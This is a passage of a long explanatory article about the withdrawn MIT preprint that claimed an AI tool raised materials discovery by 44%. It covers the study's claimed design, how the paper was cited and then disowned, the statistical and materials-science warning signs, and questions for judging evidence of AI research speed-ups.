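# The withdrawn MIT paper on AI and materials discovery, and what it teaches about evidence that AI speeds up research

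## What the paper said it had measured

Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* online in November 2024. It reported that scientists at a large US company discovered 44% more materials once they had an AI tool. The following May, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, so no figure in the paper can count as evidence of what AI did in any laboratory. The claimed design is still worth examining because much of the paper's authority came from it.

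The paper was a preprint, meaning that its author made it public before other researchers had reviewed it for a journal. Its subject was uplift, the increase in a person's or team's output caused by access to an AI tool. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same team in the same month both with and without the tool. Comparing people who chose to use the tool with people who didn't is a poor substitute, because keen and capable people may well be the first to try it. Comparing a laboratory's output before and after the tool arrived isn't much better, because budgets, staff and projects also change over those months, and any of these changes could raise output.

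### The claimed experiment

The paper described a randomised rollout, in which a company gives a tool to groups of staff at different dates chosen by lot, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Everyone eventually gets the tool, which makes this easier for an employer to accept than a trial in which half the staff go without.

The paper reports on 1,018 scientists in 221 teams at the research and development laboratory of a US firm that it does not name. According to The Decoder's *AI-supported research discovers 44% more new materials than conventional teams*, their materials included molecular compounds, crystal structures, glasses and metal alloys for use in healthcare, optics and industrial manufacturing. The scientists received the tool in three waves of 404, 419 and 195 people, starting in May 2022. The data run from May 2020 to June 2024, so they cover two years before anyone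 had the tool. A researcher can use those two years to check whether the three groups were already on similar paths, as they should have been if the waves were assigned at random.

The Decoder describes the lottery as a choice among teams rather than individual scientists. This is sensible because teammates share ideas, so if only some of them had the tool, the others would also benefit, which would blur the comparison. But it makes the experiment smaller than the headcount of 1,018 suggests, because the lottery was among 221 teams.

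Summaries of the study disagree about who assigned the tool. Reed Smith's *Recent AI paper cites evidence that AI positively impacts scientific R&D*, a law firm's digest of the findings, says the author randomised it himself, which seems to be a mistake. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) describes a company that was already introducing the tool in waves and a student who got the chance to study it. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* likewise says he treated a staggered launch as if it were a randomised experiment. The difference matters because a researcher who did not assign the tool himself has to trust the company's account of how it was assigned, and his readers have to trust his.

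### The tool and what it produced

The AI tool in the paper was a set of graph neural networks, not a chatbot. These models treat a material as a network of atoms joined by bonds. They typically describe each atom with a list of numbers and repeatedly update it using the lists of neighbouring atoms, until the lists together carry information about how the material will behave. According to Reed Smith, the paper's tool was trained on the composition and characteristics of existing materials, and when a scientist specified the properties wanted, it generated recipes for new compounds predicted to have them. The Decoder reports that the tool also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs.

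According to the paper, scientists went through the tool's suggestions, decided which were worth pursuing, and synthesised the most promising. The paper counted only materials that had come through this process as discovered. This protects the headline figure from the objection that it merely counts suggestions, which a generative model can easily produce by the thousand.

### The main regression

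To get from the laboratory's records to a single figure for uplift, the paper uses this equation:

y_it = α_i + ω_t + δD_i,t-l + ε_it

Here *i* is a unit in the study (a scientist or a team) and *t* is a period of time. The term on the left, y_it, is the outcome, for example the number of new materials that unit *i* discovered in period *t*. The term α_i is a constant for each unit that accounts for anything permanently different about it, such as unusual talent or an easy field. The term ω_t is a constant for each period that accounts for anything that affected the whole laboratory during it, such as a budget cut.

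D_i,t-l equals 1 if unit *i* already had the tool *l* periods earlier and 0 if it did not. The lag is there because research is slow, and a compound that someone thinks of in March may not exist until August. The equation is meant to estimate the coefficient δ, the treatment effect, which is the difference in an outcome that receiving the tool causes. The last term, ε_it, is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

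Suppose, as an invented example, that an early group makes 10 discoveries a year before getting the tool and 16 after, while a group still waiting for it goes from 8 to 10 over the same period. In the equation, α_i accounts for the early group's existing lead of 2, and ω_t accounts for the increase of 2 that both groups would have had anyway. The early group's total rose by 6, so δ is the remaining 4. Without the tool, the group would have made 12 discoveries, so the uplift is 4 in 12, or a third.

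An estimate like this comes with a standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero is usually considered not significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large more than one time in twenty. The paper presents its main results as far more than two standard errors from zero, although some of its tables contain errors about statistical significance.

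### From new compounds to prototypes

The paper reports that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patent applications, and produced 17% more product prototypes containing the new compounds. These figures are estimates for the last five months of the sample, when scientists had had time to get used to the tool, not averages over the whole period after the launch. They also depend more heavily on the statistical model than earlier estimates would, because a randomised rollout gives its cleanest comparison while many people are still waiting for the tool. Once the last wave has it, there is no untreated group left to compare with.

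The timing reported in the paper seems plausible. According to Reed Smith's summary, the effects on discovery and patenting appeared after five to six months, while the effect on prototypes took more than a year. That lag might explain part of the drop from 44% to 17%, since some of the new compounds would not have had time to be used in a product. The paper has no data on whether any of the materials were ever sold.

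The paper also reports a 13 to 15% gain in R&D efficiency, which weighs the extra output against the cost of the inputs. This figure is much smaller than the famous 44%, but it is arguably more relevant to a company deciding whether to buy such a tool.

The paper also reports tests of whether the additional materials were worse than old ones or small variations on them, since a rise in the count would mean little in either case. To measure quality, it compares each material's measured properties with the properties its makers were aiming for. It reports that the tool raised average quality by 13% on atomic properties and by 9% on another measure. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, written by a materials scientist for The BS Detector, explains that the paper measures novelty by comparing the positions of atoms in new and existing crystal structures, and by analysing pairs of adjacent words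 in patents. The paper reports that with the tool, new compounds were less like existing ones, patents were more original, and the share of prototypes belonging to new product lines rose from 13%.

So the paper claimed more discoveries, better ones and stranger ones, all at once. One might have expected some trade-off between the three.

### Why some scientists gained and others did not

Economists were most interested in the paper's explanation, which divides discovery into thinking up candidate materials, judging which deserve attention, and testing them by experiment. The paper describes using a large language model, Claude 3.5, to sort records of scientists' activity into these categories.

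The paper reports that the tool automated 57% of idea-generation tasks, and that the share of time scientists spent thinking up materials fell from nearly half to less than 16%. It also reports that they spent 74% more time judging candidates, and more time on experiments.

The paper reports that this shift raised output by 81% among the top tenth of scientists but brought little benefit to the bottom third. It attributes most of the gap to scientists' skill in judging which of the tool's suggestions were promising. *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, describes this as a skill scientists had before the tool arrived.

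Suppose the tool proposes 100 compounds, of which 10 are good, and a team can test only 20. A team that chooses at random will find about 2 of the good ones. If a team with sound judgment gets 6 of them into its first 20, it finds three times as many with the same equipment and the same list. When ideas were scarce, there were fewer compounds to choose from, so this skill made less difference. The paper reports that scientists with weaker judgment spent significant resources on false positives, compounds that the model predicted would work but that failed in the lab.

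The paper reported two more findings that supported the same conclusion. When asked what helped them evaluate the tool's suggestions, scientists with better judgment gave higher ratings to scientific training, experience with similar materials and intuition, but not to experience with similar AI tools. The paper also said that in the final month of the data, which the main analysis leaves out, the firm dismissed 3% of its researchers while hiring more than enough to replace them. It reported that scientists in the lowest quarter for judgment had nearly a 10% chance of dismissal or reassignment, compared with less than 2% for the rest.

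The question about evaluation came from a survey with 447 responses, in which 82% of respondents said they were less satisfied with their work than before. One scientist felt that "much of my education is now worthless", a remark that Quanta Magazine repeated. The explanation given was that the tool had taken over the creative part of the job. The Congressional Research Service linked the dissatisfaction to the less productive scientists, but they can't account for all of it. Eighty-two per cent of 447 is about 367 people, more than a third of the 1,018 scientists in the study, so some of those who gained from the tool must have been less satisfied too. Fewer than half of the scientists answered, though, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond.

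### Why economists took notice

The paper claimed to provide the first causal evidence of AI's effect on real-world research and development. Researchers had already shown that AI models could propose useful compounds, but this didn't establish that a working laboratory would invent more with one, since the proposals might be impractical or testing might be the bottleneck. Whether AI speeds up invention also matters more to economists than most questions about office software, because faster invention gives every other industry more to build with, while a tool that helps a call centre makes only one service cheaper.

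The paper also reported who gained. Earlier studies of language models at work had mostly found that the models helped the weakest workers most. The Congressional Research Service compared the paper with two of these studies. In one, thousands of software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer received GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. At Microsoft, more recent hires gained more from it. In the other, customer support agents received live suggestions from a tool trained on the best agents' conversations. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool handled calls as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't.

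Toner-Rodgers's paper reported the reverse, that AI helped the best scientists most, and attributed this to a difference between the tools. The customer support tool passed on the best workers' knowledge to everyone else, so the best had little to learn from it. The materials tool gave every scientist the same large supply of unproven suggestions, and the scientists still had to do the hard part, which was choosing among them. The Congressional Research Service thought that differences between the tools probably explained the conflicting results. If so, AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak workers in some jobs while widening it in research. The paper appeared to show that widening in an experiment with more than a thousand scientists.

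## How the paper was relied on, doubted and withdrawn

Almost everything the public knew about this experiment came through one graduate student. That made it crucial to know where the data came from, who collected them and how anyone else could confirm this. The paper described a company's internal records without naming it, so readers couldn't ask the company about them.

Dugan and Lahart told the story behind the data in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (The Wall Street Journal, November 2025). Near the end of his first semester at MIT, Toner-Rodgers told friends that an old classmate worked at a large materials company, and that he might be able to get data from an AI experiment there. The next semester he pitched the idea to David Autor, a leading labour economist at MIT. On 4 June 2024 he presented early results to about two dozen students and professors, including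 Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics that October.

People at a seminar like this can ask whether a comparison is fair or the statistics are right, but they usually have to take the speaker's word that the data exist.

### Praise, press and policy

The paper spread quickly after its release in November 2024. That month Toner-Rodgers presented it at a seminar of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the leading organisation for economic research in the United States, and it came up in congressional testimony, according to Dugan and Lahart. The journal Nature covered it weeks later. Toner-Rodgers had also submitted it to The Quarterly Journal of Economics. According to The BS Detector, his website said the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it, an encouraging step short of acceptance.

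The best-known endorsement came at the end of December in The Wall Street Journal. In *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, Justin Lahart (2024) reported that Acemoglu and Autor were both raving about the research. "It's fantastic," said Acemoglu, and Autor said he "was floored". The findings were awkward for both, since Acemoglu doubted that AI would do much for productivity and Autor hoped it would narrow inequality. Their praise was probably more persuasive because neither was welcoming support for his own position. But they were praising what the data seemed to show, and readers could not learn from their praise where the data came from.

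Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes a blog about technology and innovation, said the article caught his attention partly because its photograph showed the student between the two professors, economists whose work he had followed for years. He then summarised the paper at length for his readers. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, a web page that collects material on the case, lists The Economist among the outlets that cited the paper.

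Christine Lagarde (2025), president of the European Central Bank, also relied on the paper in *The transformative power of AI*, a speech to a conference in Frankfurt. She said early studies had suggested that AI could help lower-skilled workers most, but newer studies of more complex tasks had found that high performers gained disproportionately. For the newer finding, she cited Toner-Rodgers on scientific research and other authors on running a business and investing. She concluded that AI would probably increase inequality in the labour market even if it assisted more workers than it replaced.

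Lagarde used the paper's claim about who gained as only one of three examples, and she did not mention the 44% figure. Without the paper, she still has studies of entrepreneurs and investors but no evidence about scientists.

Benjamin Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030* also cited the paper. The article set out the arguments for and against the arrival before 2030 of artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that matches people at most knowledge work. Its forecast relied much more on trends in what AI models could do than on the paper. One trend was the length of the software tasks they could complete, measured by the time an expert would need, which grew from a few seconds in 2020 to almost an hour in 2024. That trend doesn't depend on the paper's findings, so the withdrawal does little to weaken the forecast.

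### Doubts in private, citations in public

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, came across the paper around the end of 2024. He had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and worked at Goldman Sachs. Dugan and Lahart report that he thought the technology seemed too good for its supposed date and wondered why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. On 5 January 2025 he emailed Acemoglu and Autor with questions about the paper's "academic integrity". The professors began to investigate and in February took the case to MIT's Committee on Discipline.

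On 31 January Corning, a US maker of glass and other materials, filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, over the domain name corningresearch.com. According to Dugan and Lahart, WIPO found in its written decision that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the name. He did not respond to the complaint, and Corning won control of the domain.

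Whoever controls a domain like that can create email addresses and web pages that appear to belong to the company. The BS Detector speculated that Toner-Rodgers might have used it to send himself fake emails or to host documents he could show his adviser. That would explain why an economics student wanted the domain, but it is a guess, because the reported finding covers only who registered it.

None of this stopped the paper from spreading. On 10 January, five days after Elkan's email, Daniel (2025), in *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, a short item on the website of one of MIT's own schools, repeated that both professors had raved about the research. The main events of the following months ran side by side:

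| Date in 2025 | Use and promotion of the paper | Doubts and action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | | Elkan emails Acemoglu and Autor |
| 10 January | Daniel repeats the professors' praise | |
| 31 January | | Corning files its complaint over the domain |
| February | Wladawsky-Berger summarises the findings | MIT begins its confidential review |
| 5 March | Toner-Rodgers presents the work at a Materials Research Society workshop | |
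| 27 March | The Congressional Research Service publishes its briefing | |
| 1 April | Lagarde cites the paper in Frankfurt | |
| 16 May | | MIT publishes its statement |
| 20 May | | arXiv withdraws the paper |

More than four months passed between Elkan's email and MIT's public statement. During that time, analysts in Washington and Frankfurt were citing the paper with no way of knowing that its two most prominent supporters had already referred it for investigation. Confidentiality protects students from public accusations that may turn out to be false, but in this case it also kept the doubts private while the paper was being praised in public.

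### MIT's statement and arXiv's withdrawal

On 16 May MIT announced that it had concluded from its review that the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse". It published part of a letter sent on behalf of the Committee on Discipline to arXiv, the online repository that hosted the preprint. The letter said that MIT had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

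Reliability and validity both depend on provenance. Reliability usually means that measuring the same thing again would give much the same answer, and validity that the numbers measure what they are supposed to measure. A researcher can sometimes repair a weak measure by going back to the original records, but not if nobody can establish that the records came from a real laboratory.

MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. It did not say which allegations it had examined, or that Toner-Rodgers had invented the data. But it used the word "misconduct" when explaining why it had acted, which suggests something worse than an honest mistake. It also said that the author was no longer at MIT.

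In their own statement on the same page, Acemoglu and Autor said they had brought their concerns to the university, and that even unpublished the paper was affecting discussions and projections about AI and science. They asked people not to rely on its findings in academic or public debate. This directly reversed their earlier praise, so that praise was no longer a reason to cite the paper.

MIT understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper. It had directed Toner-Rodgers to make the request, but he had not done so. MIT therefore asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, arguing that its presence might violate the repository's code of conduct. MIT also contacted The Quarterly Journal of Economics. On 20 May, arXiv's administrators withdrew the paper.

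In the days after MIT disowned the paper and before arXiv withdrew it, some readers were already calling it retracted. A commenter on the online forum post *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* objected that arXiv had not yet acted. The commenter had a point, because retraction normally means that a journal takes back something it has published, and no journal had published this paper.

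MIT says that the paper appeared on arXiv in November 2024, but arXiv's own record begins on 21 December. The paper probably circulated elsewhere first. Lagarde cited a version dated 27 November, and the Congressional Research Service linked to a copy on the author's website. The Decoder and Wladawsky-Berger also give November as the arXiv date, but both were reporting MIT's announcement and may have copied the date from it.

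### What is known about the data

MIT says nobody should trust the data, but it has not said publicly where they came from. The journalists Dugan and Lahart went further, writing that Toner-Rodgers appeared to have invented the entire study. They also reported that Corning and 3M, another large US materials company, denied running the experiment or sharing data with him.

These two denials don't prove that no company ran the experiment, but they are strong evidence because few companies fit the paper's description. Elkan could think of no other US materials companies that employed large numbers of scientists. The BS Detector named Dow and DuPont as possible too, but called none of the four a perfect fit.

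The BS Detector called the work "entirely fraudulent" on the day of MIT's announcement. Its author inferred this from the paper and MIT's statement, without access to the review. In the same article, he acknowledged that a real laboratory might have supplied data which Toner-Rodgers then manipulated, though he thought this unlikely.

Toner-Rodgers gave other students a different account in a WhatsApp message in May, according to Dugan and Lahart. He said he really had obtained data from a large materials company. The company then wanted to pull out, he said, and he faked a data-use agreement, a contract in which a data owner lets a researcher use the data. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". He did not respond to the Journal's calls and messages.

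That account conflicts with the denials if the company was Corning or 3M. Both could be true if it was another company, but then it is hard to see why he registered a domain name that included Corning's name. No other company has publicly confirmed his story.

The disagreement has limited bearing on whether to use the 44% figure. A data-use agreement is one of the main documents a researcher can produce to show where data came from, and Toner-Rodgers himself says his was a forgery. Even someone who believed him completely would have no way to confirm what the company recorded, or whether the paper's numbers matched it.

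### How one study became half of a debate

The Congressional Research Service relied on the paper in its briefing for Congress. The first version, dated 27 March 2025, contrasted Toner-Rodgers's finding about top scientists with the two studies, of software developers and customer support agents, in which AI had helped newer workers most.

The analyst attributed the disagreement to differences between the tools, and also took it to show "how much is still unknown about which workers will be most affected". Both were sensible readings of the three studies as they stood. But Toner-Rodgers's paper was the only study on one side of the disagreement, so the analyst may have been explaining a conflict that never existed.

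The Congressional Research Service produced a second version after MIT's announcement. It is dated 16 May, although the file's time stamp is from 20 May. The service removed the whole summary of the paper, changed "three" studies to "two", and deleted the contrast. It kept the sentence about how much is unknown, changing only the opening words. That sentence now comes directly after two studies that agree.

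The sentence is still true, because two studies of two occupations leave most of the labour market unexamined. But the reason for the uncertainty has changed. In March members of Congress were uncertain because the evidence seemed to conflict, and in May because there was so little of it. The service did not explain this change, and a hurried reader of the second version might well conclude that AI generally helps beginners most. That would also be a mistake, because removing a study in which the best scientists gained most leaves the briefing with no evidence about scientists, rather than evidence that weaker ones gain more.

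The briefing and Lagarde's speech both cited Toner-Rodgers's paper and the same earlier study of customer support agents, though readers may have taken them as separate confirmations. All the evidence for the claim about top scientists came from one set of records, which neither they nor the other sources had collected. The claim could still seem widely supported, because there were also the congressional testimony, the articles in Nature and The Wall Street Journal, and the blog posts.

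Suppose, for example, that any single study has a 1 in 10 chance of being badly wrong. If five independent studies reach the same result, the chance that all five are badly wrong is 1 in 100,000. If five documents cite one study, the chance that its result is badly wrong is still 1 in 10. Citations can add evidence if the people citing the paper have checked it, for instance by looking at the raw data or speaking to the company, but not if they have only summarised the abstract.

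Retelling a finding can also add errors. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that scientists with the tool spent 74% of their time evaluating candidates, but the paper had reported a 74% increase in that time.

### Who corrected what

The Congressional Research Service made one of the more thorough corrections. It removed the paper's findings and added a closing note quoting the warning against relying on the paper and acknowledging that an earlier version had included it. The service did not mention that the removal had changed the comparison between workers. Its note also still linked to the copy on Toner-Rodgers's website, where arXiv's withdrawal notice would not appear.

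Wladawsky-Berger put a postscript at the top of his post, saying that MIT had issued a press release about concerns over the research. The postscript doesn't mention that MIT had asked for the paper's withdrawal. He left the rest of the post unchanged, so readers still learn that the results "demonstrate" the potential of AI in research and "confirm" that the discoveries lead to new products. Someone who skips to the numbers could easily miss the problem.

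The Decoder reported the original findings and published a new article when MIT disowned them. People who find the first article may not look for the second.

Other pages did not change. Daniel's item about the professors' enthusiasm was still on the MIT school's website in January 2026, eight months after MIT said that nobody should rely on the paper. Lagarde's speech was still on the European Central Bank's website in July 2026, with the paper in its footnotes and no correction. A dated note beside the footnote would warn anyone who wants to cite the paper, while leaving the speech intact as a record of what she said that day.

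## Warning signs in the paper and its drafts

Readers of the preprint had no access to the data, but they could still check the paper in two ways. They could test whether its numbers and statements agreed with one another, which takes arithmetic and patience but no knowledge of materials. They could also ask whether people who know the field would find its account of the tool, the laboratory and the measurements plausible. Neither check can replace the other, because an invented study may be consistent and inconsistencies may be honest mistakes.

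### Stars that do not match the numbers

Economists usually print an estimate with its standard error and add stars to show how statistically significant it is. Anyone can check the stars by dividing the estimate by the standard error. In a large sample, the ratio must be at least about 2 for the 5% level and 2.58 for the 1% level.

An appendix table in Toner-Rodgers's paper lists an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 and marks it as significant at the 1% level. But the estimate divided by its standard error is 1.86, which is too low even for the 5% level. A table in the main text has a milder version of the same mistake. It marks an estimate of 0.066 with a standard error of 0.032 as significant at the 1% level, but the ratio is 2.06, which is enough for the 5% level but not the 1% level.

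Rounding does not explain either case. In *The (Non-)Significance of Reporting Errors in Economics*, Pütz and Bruns (2021) give authors the benefit of the doubt by considering every unrounded value that could round to the printed one. By that method, 0.195 could be between 0.1945 and 0.1955, and 0.105 between 0.1045 and 0.1055. The ratio is then between 1.84 and 1.87, well short of 2.58. For the estimate in the main text, the ratio is between 2.02 and 2.11.

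Some of the errors make the paper's results look weaker. Two appendix estimates are more than ten standard errors from zero but have fewer stars than they should for significance at the 1% level. Someone trying to make the results look better is unlikely to have made that mistake on purpose.

A stranger problem in the appendix involves the results from two standard models for counts, the Poisson and the negative binomial. The two usually give similar estimates from the same data, but the negative binomial tends to have larger standard errors because it allows the counts to vary more. In Toner-Rodgers's results, the estimates were far apart and the negative binomial's standard errors were tiny. A mistyped star can't explain that, although a badly specified model might.

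### An average gain ten times too small

A bigger inconsistency concerns the 44% itself. One of the main tables estimates how the benefit of the tool varied with scientists' skills. In simplified form, it treats each scientist's gain as

gain = δ + β × skill

where δ is the coefficient on access to the tool and β is the extra gain that comes with more skill. Toner-Rodgers centres the skill scores on zero, so a scientist of average skill scores 0. Averaged over everyone, the second term disappears, and δ should be the average gain.

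The table puts δ at 0.0015 materials a month. Before the tool, scientists discovered about 0.43 materials a year each, so a 44% rise would be

0.43 × 0.44 / 12 ≈ 0.016 materials a month,

about ten times as much. Read literally, the table implies an average gain of about 4%. This is a calculation from the paper's own numbers, and MIT has not given it as a reason for disowning the paper.

The mismatch may have an ordinary explanation. The 44% applies only to the last five months of the data, and the average over the whole period after the launch would be lower, though probably not ten times lower. A misplaced decimal point would fit better, since a coefficient of 0.015 would mean a rise of about 42%. But a reader could not tell which number was wrong without the data.

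Other numbers in the paper are consistent with each other. The three waves of 404, 419 and 195 scientists add up to 1,018. The paper reports 7.8 entries per scientist per week in the laboratory's activity logs, which for 1,018 people over four years comes to about 1.6 million, matching the paper's total. Even the dismissals are arithmetically possible. Three per cent of 1,018 is about 31 people, and the reported rates for scientists with weak and strong judgment allow for about 40 dismissals and reassignments together.

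These successes are weak evidence that the data existed, because someone inventing a total could multiply the other figures to make it match. Inventing a set of regression tables that agree with one another is much harder, unless the inventor first makes up the individual records and then analyses them.

### A tool ahead of its time

Elkan doubted the date of the technology, which the first scientists supposedly received in May 2022, and published research gives this doubt some support. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (2025), a review of the field, dates the Crystal Diffusion Variational Autoencoder to 2021. Another review, *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), describes it as the first model to generate crystal structures by diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The model fixed the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit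 before diffusion began, a restriction that later models removed.

The date alone doesn't show that the tool in the paper was impossible, because the tool used a different method and a company can be ahead of what academics publish. But the company would have needed a system that handled much more than crystals and was reliable enough for hundreds of staff, at a time when researchers were still publishing early prototypes.

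This breadth troubled the materials specialists most. The physicist who wrote *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* knew of nobody who would use the same machine-learning tool for ceramics, glasses and polymers, and described glass as incredibly difficult to model. Robert Palgrave, a professor of inorganic chemistry and materials science at University College London, objected that methods which calculate a material's properties from its atoms really work only for simple crystals. A crystal repeats one small arrangement of atoms, so a computer can describe the whole crystal by working on a single unit, but a glass has no repeating unit. Many metal alloys are also hard to model, because different elements occupy the same positions in the crystal more or less at random. About a third of the scientists in the paper worked on metals and alloys.

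The size of the gain is less suspicious. A commenter on the physicist's post noted that companies selling machine-learning software for materials research had claimed for about a decade that it cut the experiments needed to reach a performance target by 50 to 70%. If experiments were the only bottleneck, halving the number needed per target would let a laboratory reach twice as many targets, so 44% more materials would look modest. These are partly marketing claims, and they concern software for choosing experiments on a particular problem, but an informed reader who knew of them might have found the reported gain believable.

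### A laboratory that nobody recognised

Palgrave also wondered what company really had a thousand scientists trying to discover new materials all day. The BS Detector made the same objection in more detail. Its author argued that only a small fraction of researchers work on discovery, even at the largest materials companies, and that few companies spread a large research effort so evenly across unrelated materials. The laboratory sounded to him like an economics student's idea of one, and he doubted that any real company had hundreds of teams of similar size, doing similar tasks and recording the same measures of success.

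Elkan's question about secrecy is harder to judge. He told Dugan and Lahart that a company with software this valuable "should be boasting about it". Some companies prefer to hide an advantage from competitors, but the paper reported a 39% rise in patent applications. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so competitors would have seen many of the inventions anyway.

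The BS Detector and the physicist both asked why a company would run such an elaborate experiment and then give the results to a new PhD student. Economists might have found this less odd, since they often study company records on condition that they don't name the company. The physicist also asked why no supervisor was a co-author. This is a weaker warning sign, because economics students commonly write papers alone, and the physicist admitted to knowing little about economics.

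### One score for every material

The paper's quality score was a single number that combined how well a material met its various property targets. Toner-Rodgers's examples of properties were band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) and refractive index (how strongly a material bends light).

The BS Detector objected that materials scientists rarely have a single target value for each property, and that some properties vary on a logarithmic scale. Electrical conductivity, for instance, differs by more than twenty powers of ten between a good metal and a good insulator, so missing a target by a factor of ten might be a near miss. Most transparent solids have a refractive index between about 1.4 and 3, so nobody could miss a target for it by a factor of ten. A score that treats both properties the same way will mostly reflect which properties a team was working on.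 The BS Detector added that companies often want improvements in durability, cost or ease of manufacture, which are harder to express as one number.

The novelty score has a worse problem because it relies on comparing atomic positions, which The BS Detector considered very demanding even for specialists. Toner-Rodgers gave few details of how he did it. New alloys resemble older alloys to a very different degree than new polymers resemble older polymers, so the scores need careful adjustment before anyone can pool them, but the paper describes none. Glasses also have no crystal structure to compare.

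The BS Detector's author also noticed that the graph of these scores looked much like one in a study of new drugs that Toner-Rodgers cites. He thought the shape made sense for drugs but not for a broad mixture of materials, and called it a possible smoking gun. He judged the resemblance by eye, so it doesn't prove copying. But it is a more serious sign than a wrong star, because there is no obvious reason why an honest analysis of alloys, glasses and polymers would produce that shape.

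### Results without loose ends

Nearly every outcome in the paper improved, and nearly every improvement was statistically significant. According to The BS Detector, a real trial on such a complicated subject would have given more ambiguous results. Suppose a study measures ten outcomes that a tool truly improves, and has an 80% chance of detecting each improvement. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of detecting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

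That argument is weaker if the effects are very large, because a study will then detect almost all of them, or if the outcomes move together, as discoveries and patents presumably do. The side results are more suspicious, since they fitted the main explanation so neatly. The BS Detector asked why scientists with better judgment should systematically give higher marks in the survey. Its author also expressed disbelief at the dismissals, which came too late to affect the main analysis but still supported its conclusion.

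Another commenter on the physicist's post found it odd that the best scientists gained the most from AI. This is poor evidence of fabrication, because a finding that contradicts earlier studies may be either a mistake or a valuable new result.

### What changed between drafts

Dugan and Lahart obtained two drafts that most readers never saw, one from April 2024 and one from September. Between the two, the number of teams of scientists fell from 421 to 221, and the share of idea generation done by AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. When the reporters asked Autor whether he had seen the earlier draft, he said he couldn't comment but that "these are legitimate questions".

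The change in the share of idea generation could have an innocent explanation. Toner-Rodgers said he had used Claude 3.5 to classify the scientists' activities, but Anthropic did not release that model until June 2024. He must have used another method in April, which could easily have given a different percentage.

The change from 421 teams to 221 is harder to excuse because a count of teams doesn't depend on a statistical model. The numbers differ by one digit, so one may be a typing error. Otherwise, the drafts describe different experiments. With 1,018 scientists, 421 teams would have about 2.4 members each and 221 teams about 4.6. Since the company supposedly chose teams at random, losing 200 teams would also nearly halve the number of randomized units. Toner-Rodgers could have had a good reason, such as merging small groups that worked together, but a supervisor comparing the drafts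 should have asked why the number changed.

### Should readers have known?

The table errors are weak evidence that the paper's admirers were careless, because honest papers contain such errors too. Pütz and Bruns checked 30,993 statistical tests in 370 articles from three leading economics journals, including The Quarterly Journal of Economics, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted his paper. Only 1.3% of the tests had significance stars that contradicted the numbers, but 35.8% of the articles contained at least one such error. When asked, authors most often said they had made a mistake moving results from statistical software into the document.

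Other surveys found the same kind of problem. *Reporting errors and biases in published empirical findings* (Bruns, Asanov and colleagues, 2019) found at least one inconsistent result in 45% of its sample of articles on innovation, Toner-Rodgers's subject. *Automated Interpretation of Statistical Tables to Assess Reporting Errors* (Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues) used software to check a much larger set of economics articles. In 14.8% of them, at least one main test had an error that altered its significance.

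Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 papers rest on invented data, and that all 100 contain a wrong star. If 35.8% of the 9,900 honest papers also contain one, that adds 3,544 papers. Finding a wrong star would then raise the chance that a paper's data are invented from 1% to only about 2.7%. Toner-Rodgers's paper had at least four such errors, but that is not extraordinary, since the affected articles in Pütz and Bruns's sample averaged about three.

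The wrong significance stars point mainly to carelessness, as does the tiny average gain if it came from a misplaced decimal point. The materials objections point more towards data that might not exist, because careless typing wouldn't explain how a company had a tool that works on glass, or a single measure of novelty for alloys and polymers. The number of teams could fit either explanation.

Even specialists could miss the more serious signs. The physicist had read the paper before the scandal and noticed a lack of expertise in materials, but still took its findings at face value. The BS Detector's author saw the press coverage and didn't open the paper, because it seemed unsurprising that AI tools would make researchers more productive. A statistician who went through the tables after MIT's announcement found several of the errors, but doubted he would have noticed any problem if someone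 had just sent him the paper.

Peer review might not have stopped the paper. A referee who spotted the wrong significance stars would probably have listed them in a report, and Toner-Rodgers could have corrected them and resubmitted a more convincing paper. The materials objections would have been harder to fix, but an economics journal might not have asked a materials scientist to review the paper. According to The BS Detector, it would probably have passed peer review if it had attracted less attention.

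Some people saw the problems in time. Palgrave was publicly questioning the paper in December 2024, partly because novelty in materials is hard to define. Elkan wrote to the professors within days of the Wall Street Journal article. Both knew enough about the technology to ask whether it could do what the paper described. Most people citing the paper were interested in jobs and productivity, so they were unlikely to see a chemist's doubts about crystal structures.

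## What a study of AI speed-up must show to be relied on

Someone who knows nothing about crystals or glass can still ask four questions about any study that puts a number on an AI speed-up:

1. Do the data exist, and has someone independent of the author confirmed it?
2. Does the comparison isolate the effect of the tool?
3. Does the outcome measure something that matters?
4. Does the result carry over to the setting where the reader wants to use it?

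Randomisation helps only with the comparison between researchers who have the AI tool and those who don't. A description of random assignment can't show that the assignment took place, that the new compounds are worth counting, or that another laboratory would gain as much. Readers who trusted Toner-Rodgers's paper because of its reported randomised rollout had, at best, a reason to trust the comparison, and they needed other evidence for the remaining three points.

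If a study fails on any of the four questions, its speed-up figure is unreliable. If it has a 90% chance of passing each question, and the chances are independent, it has only a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing all four.

### How doubt about the data changes an estimate

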